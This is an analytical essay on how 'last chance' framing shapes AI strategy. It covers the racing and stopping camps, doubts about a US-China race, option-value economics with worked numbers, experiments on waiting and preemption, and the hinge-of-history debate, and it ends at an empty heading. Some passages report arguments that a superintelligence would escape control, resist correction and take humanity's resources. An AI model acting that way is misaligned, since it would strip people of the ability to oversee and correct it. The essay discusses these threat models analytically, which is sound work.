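# How last-chance framing affects judgment in AI strategy

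## What is last-chance framing, and who uses it about AI?

Last-chance framing presents a decision as the final opportunity to obtain a good outcome or avoid a disaster. Sellers, campaigners and wartime leaders have long relied on it, and in the 2020s it became a standard form of argument about artificial intelligence (AI). People use it to argue for opposite policies. Some say the United States must build the most powerful AI before China does, because whoever comes second may never catch up. Others say governments must ban such AI while they can, because nobody will be able to control it once it exists. Both camps have two thresholds in mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

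VandeHei (2026), who falls between the camps because he wants both fast development and a strong regulator, also uses the framing. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, he warned that without action in Washington the odds of worst-case outcomes would "explode, likely early next year", and that the United States "may never have more leverage" to shape joint rules with China. He bases the date on private conversations with insiders.

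A last-chance claim can be true and still lead people to reason badly. Testing whether the claim is true requires different evidence from testing how believing it affects judgment.

### The three parts of a last-chance claim

Every last-chance claim combines three statements: an option that exists now will disappear (the closing claim), losing it would have very large or irreversible consequences (the stakes claim), and some action open to the decision-maker would work (the remedy claim). "Do it now" follows only if all three are true. If the option will still exist next year, the decision-maker can wait and learn more. If a mistake would be minor or repairable, missing the chance does little harm. If the proposed action would fail, urgency is a reason to look for a different one.

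The closing claim can refer to a deadline, a window or a critical period. A deadline is a stated time after which nobody can make the choice, such as a court's last date for filing an appeal. A window is a limited period in which an action is possible or will work, and its end may be uncertain. A critical period is a time when choices are thought to affect the long-run future far more than choices made before or after it. Believing that the 2020s are a critical period for AI is a reason to pay close attention, but it does not imply that any one vote or budget is the last chance, because the decade may still hold many chances to correct course. An estimate of "one to two years" describes a window with an uncertain end, and treating it as a deadline adds precision that the estimate lacks.

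People should take a real deadline into account. A judgment is distorted when it departs from what the same evidence would support without the last-chance framing. Suppose two officials read the same file on a rival's weapons program, and one of them also hears that this is the last budget in which the answer will matter. That remark may properly change how soon the official acts. If it also makes the official more confident that the proposed program will succeed, the extra confidence is distortion, because the remark has no bearing on the program's chances.

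Three biases seem likely enough to deserve testing. The first is overconfidence, which is being more certain of one's judgments or plans than the evidence or the record supports. People who feel that a plan has to work may come to believe that it will. The second is centralization, the shift of authority to fewer people or organizations. Emergencies sometimes do call for this shift, so it counts as a bias only where people accept more of it than the situation warrants. The third is neglect of option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when more information is expected. Framing a decision as "now or never" rules out waiting before anyone has worked out what waiting would be worth.

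Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about seventy of them happen.

### The argument for building first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* gives two reasons that time is short. Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories guard their secrets so poorly that they would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He also wrote that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each improvement speeds up the next, which leaves only "a limited window before someone ahead will have irreversibly pulled away".

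Aschenbrenner illustrates the stakes with the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead in the war. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided outcome, and might let its holder find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that such an advantage could make a dictatorship permanent.

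His remedy is for the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years. They could then "cash in" part of that lead, for example by pausing for six months of safety work at a dangerous moment, and offer China a settlement from a position of strength. He considers a treaty before that point "fanciful", since either side could cheat in secret and a lead of a few months would be decisive.

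The remedy is the weakest part of the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that it works only if China does not act while the United States acquires the power to disarm it. It also requires a US government willing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also equip a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" in the early phase. A more decisive advantage gives rivals a stronger reason to attack before anyone gains it, so the claim about the stakes partly undermines the remedy it is meant to support.

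The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, reached a similar conclusion with much less argument. Its *2024 Report to Congress* opens its list of 32 recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a priority rating for national defense orders. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The commission asserts in its executive summary that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power. It also finds there that the United States is ahead in most of the ingredients of AI, with China advancing rapidly. The United States might still need to act urgently despite its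 lead, but anyone arguing that it does would have to show how quickly it could lose that lead.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, told Axios (2025) that he had said to his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and should not count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This has some merit as a planning rule, since a country that waits for proof may get it too late. But it assumes that the chance to act is running out, so no report of slow Chinese progress could count against that claim.

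### The argument for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. They reason that developers train modern AI rather than designing it line by line, so they cannot choose its goals precisely. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would take the resources people need to live, and it would not let anyone correct it once it had escaped control. On this argument, the last chance to stop ends when the first such system exists, whoever builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of the advanced chips that training requires.

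They do not offer a date. Yudkowsky had already argued in TIME in March 2023 that the key thresholds "may not be obvious" and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. This uncertainty is a reason to stop early, but it doesn't help in choosing a year, and the same reasoning would have applied equally in 2023 and in each year since. By September 2026, Soares was arguing in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* for immediate action on the warning signs.

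Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, uses last-chance framing to call for government action. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion piece in Time, Miotti (2026) wrote that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". To argue that time is short, Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, had pointed to the many experts who expect superintelligence within five years and to the lack of any known way to control it. As a precedent for a joint response, he cited the ozone layer, which began to stabilize after countries acted together. He also appeals to self-interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), arguing that no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, proposes that Britain first ban the development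 of superintelligence on its own soil and then assemble a coalition. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills taking up the idea in both the United States and Britain.

The ozone precedent is weaker than it looks, because a country that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might gain everything Aschenbrenner describes, far more than the little money it would have made by secretly producing the banned chemicals. Aschenbrenner uses the climate treaties as his precedent instead, and asks how they have gone. Miotti has to reply that the secret builder would lose control too, so cheating would be pointless. If governments believed that, a ban would be far easier to maintain, but it would still be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues, who also fear losing control, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence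 on widely available hardware.

Much of the disagreement between the camps is therefore about control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions that Miotti co-wrote, describes a "dominance doctrine" and an "extinction doctrine" that largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. They disagree about whether the builders of superintelligence could keep it under control. The dominance doctrine holds that they could, so the catastrophe would be a rival building it first, while the extinction doctrine holds that they could not, so it would be a catastrophe for anyone to build it.

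| Source | Closing claim | Stakes claim | Remedy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Argues that secrets will leak and leads will compound; assumes a full Chinese effort | Argues at length | Argues that a lead buys time for safety; assumes the leader will use it that way |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Asserts a first-mover advantage | Asserts a shift in the balance of power | Asserts, on the model of the Manhattan Project |
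| Yudkowsky and Soares | Argue that there is no second attempt; give no date | Argue at length | Argue for a monitored worldwide halt |
| Miotti | Appeals to expert forecasts | Appeals to scientists' warnings | Argues from shared interest and the ozone precedent |

In all four cases, the date is the least certain part. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have quickly moved earlier since then, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. Such a large shift in three years is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but it also makes the forecasts a poor basis for naming the last possible moment.

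### Is there a race to win?

The case for racing to build AGI assumes that a rival is trying to build it first, an assumption the case for stopping doesn't need. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among four assumptions that the case for racing requires: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or is likely to.

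They show the racer's logic with a prisoner's dilemma, using a small table of payoffs for two countries. If the other country holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other country races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the order of these figures matters. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

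Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. If the 4 in the table drops below 3 to account for the chance that a lone racer loses control of what it builds, racing is the best choice only for a country that expects the other to race. A country that expects restraint does better by holding back. The best choice then depends on what each country believes about the other, which is why China's real intentions matter so much.

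Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, has pressed that question hardest. In a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). One of his co-authors lays out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). China's most comprehensive national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through industry, lift the economy and cope with an aging population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. That last point seems the strongest,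 because a government can more easily leave an ambition out of a published plan than hide a national concentration of chips.

The article also traces who gained from the story. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Companies have since cited China when opposing safety testing in California and when seeking defense contracts. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essays appeared, and it reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. These interests are a reason to check the story carefully, but they do not prove it false.

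There is a serious case that the competition is real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, three leading Chinese developers, have all said they are pursuing AGI. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Chinese companies are also working hard to close the gap. Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to train their own models on its model's answers, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Developers that start late can still catch up. Aschenbrenner recalls that Google looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He adds that China built roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Beijing could also end up with AGI without racing for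 it, if a Chinese company developed it commercially and the state then intervened.

Transformer reports most of the same facts about Chinese ambitions but says the sums are small. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The evidence suggests that companies on both sides compete hard and several Chinese ones want AGI, but the Chinese state has shown little public sign of organizing a drive for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips.

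They worry mainly that belief in a race could cause one. China may feel compelled to race once it believes that the United States is racing, and in the modified payoff table that belief alone is enough to make it do so. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

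Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, make another argument against the closing claim. Even if both countries are racing, they argue, there is no finish line, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI said little about the methods behind its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Aschenbrenner also believes that AI knowledge leaks, but he thinks tighter security can fix this, while Arbel and Tokson consider it a lasting feature of the technology. They concede that some leads do last, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that AI able to improve itself is the most likely source of another. But they doubt that its gains would compound fast enough, given the limits of hardware and electricity. Their doubt is reasonable, but both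 it and the opposing view are forecasts, since nobody has observed a full cycle of self-improvement.

### If AI spreads like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the last-chance picture that the racing and stopping camps share. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes inventing new methods from building useful products and from adoption, which is slow. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI follows that path, its effects will arrive over decades, societies will have repeated chances to adjust, and few mistakes will be permanent. Amadori and colleagues classify similar views as a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order.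 China's planners, who compare AI to steam engines and electricity, sound closer to this view than to Aschenbrenner's.

The rapid progress in models' capabilities in 2026 does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because their timetable concerns adoption, and hospitals, courts and factories still have to buy, test and trust new systems. Inside AI companies, though, adoption has been quick. Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. Attackers can also skip the slow steps, while a hospital defending itself might still have to wait for its purchasing department. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, the most dangerous level on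 its own scale, in one of its models.

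## When is it right to act before an opportunity closes?

Someone who hears that an opportunity is about to close has to compare acting now with waiting. Economists have had a theory of this comparison since 1974, which they developed to explain why waiting is often worth more than it seems.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the development of wild land. Developers who hold back this year can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, leaving it alone for now has extra value because they can still use what they learn. An efficient policy will therefore generally restrict development somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from a plan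 for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk, because this method ignores what they will learn later.

Waiting has option value only when a choice is hard to reverse, its outcome is uncertain and more can be learned before deciding, as the OECD points out in a discussion of cost-benefit analysis. If people could easily undo a choice, they would risk little by making it now. If they already knew the outcome, they would learn nothing by waiting. If no new information is coming, they would face the same uncertain choice later. A government that delays a decision about AI without funding any research or testing in the meantime may therefore gain very little.

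Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the theory to companies deciding when to buy equipment, hire workers or develop products. The standard rule had been to invest whenever the expected returns at least cover the cost. List and Haigh's experimental test of the theory, also titled *Investment under Uncertainty* (2010), explains that this rule leaves out a cost, because a company that invests today gives up the chance to stay out after bad news. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) had already stated a better rule, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. To call something a last chance is to claim that the cost of deferring is very high.

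*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the prospect of learning does not always favor the more flexible choice, for example when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The case for waiting is strongest when the choice is all-or-nothing, which is how last-chance claims usually present it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can launch a program that it cannot later reverse. The program has a 0.6 chance of succeeding, for a gain of 100, and a 0.4 chance of failing, for a loss of 100. Launching now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so under the standard rule the government should go ahead.

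Now suppose a study due next year will show whether the program would succeed. A government that waits can launch after good news and gain 100, or stay out after bad news and lose nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, three times as much as launching now. The extra 40 is the option value, which comes entirely from avoiding the failure.

The option may disappear before the study is ready, though. If the probability of that is *q*, waiting is worth 60(1 − *q*), which is more than 20 as long as *q* is below 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60% should therefore still wait, even though it will probably lose the option.

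Real studies are less reliable, so suppose this one is right 75% of the time. The government will then get good news and succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and get good news and fail with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Waiting is worth (45 − 10)(1 − *q*), or 35(1 − *q*), and the threshold falls to 3/7. If the study were right 60% of the time or less, the government would gain nothing by waiting, because success would still be at least as likely as failure even after bad news.

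Sometimes the closing causes harm beyond the lost opportunity, as when a rival gains a lead or pollution destroys a fishery. If that harm is 50 and the study is perfect, waiting is worth 60(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, and the threshold for *q* is 4/11.

| Version of the example | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect study, no closing cost | 60(1 − *q*) | 2/3 (67%) |
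| Study right 75% of the time | 35(1 − *q*) | 3/7 (43%) |
| Perfect study, closing costs 50 | 60(1 − *q*) − 50*q* | 4/11 (36%) |
| Study right 75% of the time, closing costs 50 | 35(1 − *q*) − 50*q* | 3/17 (18%) |

So the same 40% chance of closing is a reason to wait in the first two versions and a reason to act in the last two. To judge whether a window is closing too fast to wait, we also need to know what we would learn by waiting and what we would lose if it closed.

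The case for acting early depends partly on how large the possible gain is relative to the possible loss. In the basic version, a government that waits avoids an expected loss of 40 but risks losing an expected gain of 60 with probability *q*. Acting is right when 60*q* exceeds 40, which means *q* must be above 2/3. Multiplying both the gain and the loss by a million leaves this threshold unchanged, so enormous stakes are not in themselves a reason to hurry. Raising only the gain lowers the threshold. If success brought a gain of 400 and failure still meant a loss of 100, the threshold would be 1/6.

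If an opportunity cannot close, the size of the possible gain does not affect whether to act now or wait. Only the severity of the bad outcome matters, because a patient investor will collect the good outcome anyway. Economists call this the bad news principle. If the opportunity might close, the size of the gain matters again, which is why arguments for racing get much of their force from pairing a large prize with a short window. The danger of losing control of a superintelligence counts in favor of waiting, as part of the loss that waiting might avoid.

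An exaggerated *q* can reverse a sound decision. Suppose the true figure in the basic version is 0.3, which makes waiting worth 42, but an adviser persuades the government that it is 0.7. Waiting now seems to be worth 18, less than the 20 from launching, so the government launches. It gives up 22 in expected value, even though it judged the program itself correctly. If the adviser had exaggerated only to 0.6, the government would still have waited and lost nothing. Estimating the chance that a whole period of history is critical is harder, but even a rough estimate is enough when it is far from the threshold.

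The longer the study takes, the more likely the option is to close before it ends. If an option has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, the cumulative probability passes 2/3 in the eleventh year, so waiting is worthwhile if the answer arrives within ten years. At 20% a year, the answer has to arrive within four. Estimating how quickly a window is closing is therefore of limited use without also estimating how quickly people are learning.

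### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Governments can also lose a lot by underestimating *q*. In the version with a closing cost of 50 and a perfect study, a government that waits for an option that is certain to close ends up with −50, while acting would have given it an expected gain of 20. Waiting therefore leaves it 70 worse off. Acting too early forgoes at most 40.

Environmental economists have long recognized that doing nothing can have irreversible effects, just as acting can. A society may be unable to recover the money it spends on pollution controls if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but if it leaves an ecosystem unprotected while it studies the question, it may learn the ecosystem's value only after the damage is beyond repair. In that case, delay doesn't keep options open, because it removes the more important option of preserving the ecosystem.

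Each camp in the AI debate sees the other's preferred course as the irreversible one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this about building a superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner thinks it about a halt that lets a rival pull away. Option value theory can't settle which of them is right, but under it each side must show that its own course would leave more room for correction, and count what might be lost in the meantime.

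A government may also be able to pay to keep the opportunity open for longer. In the basic example with a *q* of 0.8, waiting is worth only 12 and the government should launch. If it could lower *q* to 0.3, waiting would be worth 42, so it should be willing to pay up to 22 to do so. Proposals to slow AI development are partly an attempt to gain time in this way, and the same calculation can be used to find the most that the extra time is worth.

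### Do people wait long enough?

In simple settings, many people see the value of waiting. List and Haigh offered students contracts that cost 10 units. In one version, a student who bought at once received 3 units immediately, and then either 12 or 1 more depending on the color of a ball drawn from a bingo cage. A student who waited saw the ball before deciding but gave up the 3 units. In two other versions, buying at once was better under the standard rule but waiting was better under option value theory, and 79% and 81% of the students waited. List and Haigh also tested professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who responded to changes in the bad payoff but not in the good one, as the bad news principle implies.

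Other evidence also suggests that people don't simply ignore option value, though it doesn't show that they always wait when they should. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that option value theory explains both the size and the timing of investments by Canadian copper mines.

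People do worse when they have to work out for themselves how long to wait. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) had subjects follow an investment whose value rose and fell at random and which could expire at any time. Each subject chose when to pay a fixed cost and collect the value. The best policy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain percentage, which depended on how fast the value tended to grow, how much it fluctuated and how likely the investment was to expire. Subjects came close to this percentage on average when it was low, but they invested too soon when it was higher.

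With practice, however, subjects waited longer in the conditions that called for it, and by the last 20 rounds they were approaching the best policy. Their early mistakes therefore look more like inexperience than a fixed bias. But leaders who face a last-chance claim may not be able to learn the same way, because they may never make the same decision twice or find out what waiting would have brought.

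### Waiting when a rival may move first

In *Preemption Games* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010), Anderson, Friedman and Oprea added competitors to the same kind of task. Their 72 subjects, undergraduates in California, watched a line on a screen that moved up or down by 3% every fifth of a second. At each step the opportunity had a 0.7% chance of vanishing in some sessions and a 0.3% chance in others, so it lasted an average of about half a minute or a little over a minute, respectively. Each player had a private cost between 50 and 80. Players invested alone in some rounds and competed in groups of three in others, where the first to invest took the whole profit.

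Players on their own typically invested too early. They invested when the value reached about 80 in the sessions with the shorter-lived opportunity and about 87 in the others, but with an average cost of 65, they should have waited for roughly 98 and 117. In groups of three, where somebody else could take the opportunity, they typically invested at 66 or 67 in both types of session, so the chance that it would vanish by itself hardly affected when they invested.

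Investing at 66 made sense for most of these players, because anyone who held out for 117 against two rivals would almost always have ended up with nothing. Anderson and colleagues found that the groups played close to the game's equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The player with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. But competition removed most of the profit from waiting. At the start of the competitive rounds, players aimed for a profit of 7 or 8 points, while a lone investor could have held out for more than 30.

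Over 25 rounds, the competitors in the groups also became more impatient and settled for smaller and smaller profits, whereas lone investors with enough practice had learned to wait. On average, the competitors invested a little earlier than was best even against such hasty rivals, though this cost them little money in this game.

Rushing could do far more harm outside the experiment. In the game, investing always succeeded and the software did not let anyone invest at a loss, but a country that rushes to build a superintelligence has no such protection. The rules also guaranteed that the winner took everything, which Arbel and Tokson deny is true of AI. The experiment is good evidence that people who believe they are in a winner-take-all race will act early, and that they are often right to do so if the belief is true. It is not evidence about whether the United States and China are in such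 a race.

### Paying too much to keep doors open

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) found that people hold on to threatened options too much, the opposite of what we would expect if they generally undervalued flexibility. Subjects played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click paid a small random sum. In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and the rooms all paid an average of 3 cents a click. Moving to another room used up a click. In one condition, the doors stayed open throughout. In the other, a door shrank with every click spent elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 such clicks.

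People facing shrinking doors changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for people whose doors stayed open. They gave up 14% of the profit they could have earned by staying in one room, while the other group gave up 8%. These subjects did not know that the rooms were equally good, so some of the switching may have been sensible exploration. But in a second experiment, Shin and Ariely let some people practice first and told others that the rooms had identical averages, and the shrinking doors still made them switch more. Charging an extra 3 cents per move did not remove the effect either.

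In the last experiment, some players could bring a vanished door back at any time for free, so they lost no flexibility when it disappeared. They still switched doors 10.4 times on average, compared with 12.8 for players whose doors vanished permanently and 6.1 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were mainly trying to avoid the experience of losing an option, and cared less about the choices it would give them later.

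Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, think this habit may be sensible in some environments but not in this one. An animal feeding in a patch that is running out of food needs to know where else it can go. They repeated the game with 63 students in imaginary casinos and again found more switching under threat, 8.9 moves against 5.5 when the students expected payoffs to stay steady. The threat had its largest effect when students believed that a slot machine would pay less the longer they used it, which is when an alternative would be most useful. But the machines did not actually pay less with use, and the students who switched more under threat did not choose better machines overall.

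People also abandon inferior options more readily when the differences are easier to detect. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) found this in *When to Walk Away*, using a similar game with nine options. In AI strategy, the differences are very hard to detect, since experts disagree even about which options are good.

These results rule out a general claim that people neglect option value. Lone investors often act too soon when the right waiting time is long, but people also give up too much to keep options they hardly need when those options are about to disappear. Both mistakes could happen because people dislike seeing an option vanish and do whatever prevents it. The only sure way to avoid losing the option is to take the opportunity in the investment game and to keep clicking on the door in the door game. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and the lone investors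 may have acted too soon simply because the problem was hard.

If the explanation is right, the effect of last-chance framing depends on which option seems to be disappearing. An official who hears that the chance to build first is ending would be inclined to build too soon, but if the same official heard that the chance to stop was ending, they might give up too much to preserve it.

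## How often have last-chance claims been right?

A government deciding whether to wait needs to estimate the chance that its option will disappear. People who make last-chance claims usually say that chance is high, so it helps to know how often such claims have come true. Philosophers have mostly debated the broadest version, that the present is a critical period for the whole human future. Narrower past warnings that gave dates can be checked against what happened.

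### Is the present unusually decisive?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and he later called the present "the hinge of history". He gave almost no argument for this. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) set out to test the claim. He measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do with a given amount of resources by spending them then rather than investing them for later. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential.

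MacAskill argues that people should set their prior, the probability they give a claim before looking at the specific evidence, by treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for a critical period rests on informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill doubts that their Bayes factor could be anywhere near 10 million.

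He also thinks that people who conclude they live at the most influential moment ever should suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. They may have overrated the events in front of them. He cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states, calling this "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and saying that nobody could do it later. Qin did unify China in 221 BC, but the dynasty soon collapsed and the Han got a second chance, reuniting the country by 202 BC. The Han built on Qin's conquests, so this isn't a clean test of Li Si's claim.

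MacAskill's other argument is that people have become more influential as they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and saw slavery as natural, so a philanthropist then would have done better to pass money on to us. People in later centuries may know far more than we do. This is the option value argument applied over centuries, and it has the same weakness, since extinction or a permanent takeover could remove the option before anyone uses the new knowledge. MacAskill would count that risk separately, as a discount on the future. Mogensen (2022) criticizes both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* and finds the definition of influence ambiguous.

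### How the choice of prior changes the answer

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, replied to an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and objected mainly to the prior. Extinction can happen only once, and so can a permanent lock-in of one group's values. The chance of either happening in a given century should therefore be lower for more distant centuries, because it may already have happened by then.

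Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event could have happened in each of *n* periods and never did, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that it will happen in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. But Ord prefers to count lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance around 5%.

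MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results elsewhere. Under it, the first human would have had to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. The answer also depends on whether the count begins with the species, with farming or with the Industrial Revolution. Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit questions about strength, but would keep it for cases such as events that can happen only once.

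Ord and MacAskill were partly discussing different claims. Ord's prior concerns whether a decisive event is about to happen, which is close to the closing claim. MacAskill's concerns whether people today are the best placed to do something about it, which also involves the remedy claim. Someone could think the first is likely and the second unlikely.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, defended a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021), he grants that a skeptic could start from a probability of 1 in 100,000, or less than 1 in 10 million if civilization will last for billions of years. But he thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when that happens.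 Other evidence then has to raise the probability roughly a hundredfold.

Part of that evidence is economic. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and Karnofsky calculates that it cannot keep growing at its current rate for more than about 8,000 more years. MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument against his own view. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would be producing 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He replies that this makes the next few thousand years special, but not our own lifetimes in particular.

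The probability that a last-chance claim is right depends heavily on the prior probability assigned to it. In a 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that people at the real hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have mistakenly seen equally convincing signs. This gives a Bayes factor of 100, meaning that the signs multiply the prior odds by 100. But he also lists eras that might have looked decisive to people living in them, including early Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. If ten of the hundred centuries would have looked that way, the factor is only 10. A prior of 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19, which a factor of 10 raises to 10 to 19, or a probability of 34%.

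| Prior | Starting probability | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, uniform over 100,000 centuries | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Karnofsky | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Ord, counting lives | 5% | 34% | 84% |

The same evidence gives answers from negligible to probable, depending on the prior. No experiment can show which prior is right, so people who are unsure should give some weight to several, and even a modest weight on Ord's second figure rules out a negligible answer. In 2019 MacAskill put his own probability at 0.1–1% and called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

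His view has since changed considerably. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said that people who reasoned from how things work in detail had done better at predicting early COVID-19, solar power and AI progress than people who expected broad trends to continue. He called this an informal test, and he may have remembered his colleagues' successes more readily than their failures.

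A high probability for the century doesn't imply a high probability for any particular year. If a 34% chance were spread evenly over a hundred years, the chance in each year would be about a third of one percent. AI progress is uneven, and a single decade could well contain most of the risk, but showing that requires evidence about AI, which a prior can't supply. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky himself advises readers not to rush to "do something", but to take steps that are good on almost any view and that put them in a better position to act later.

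### Does safety follow a brief period of danger?

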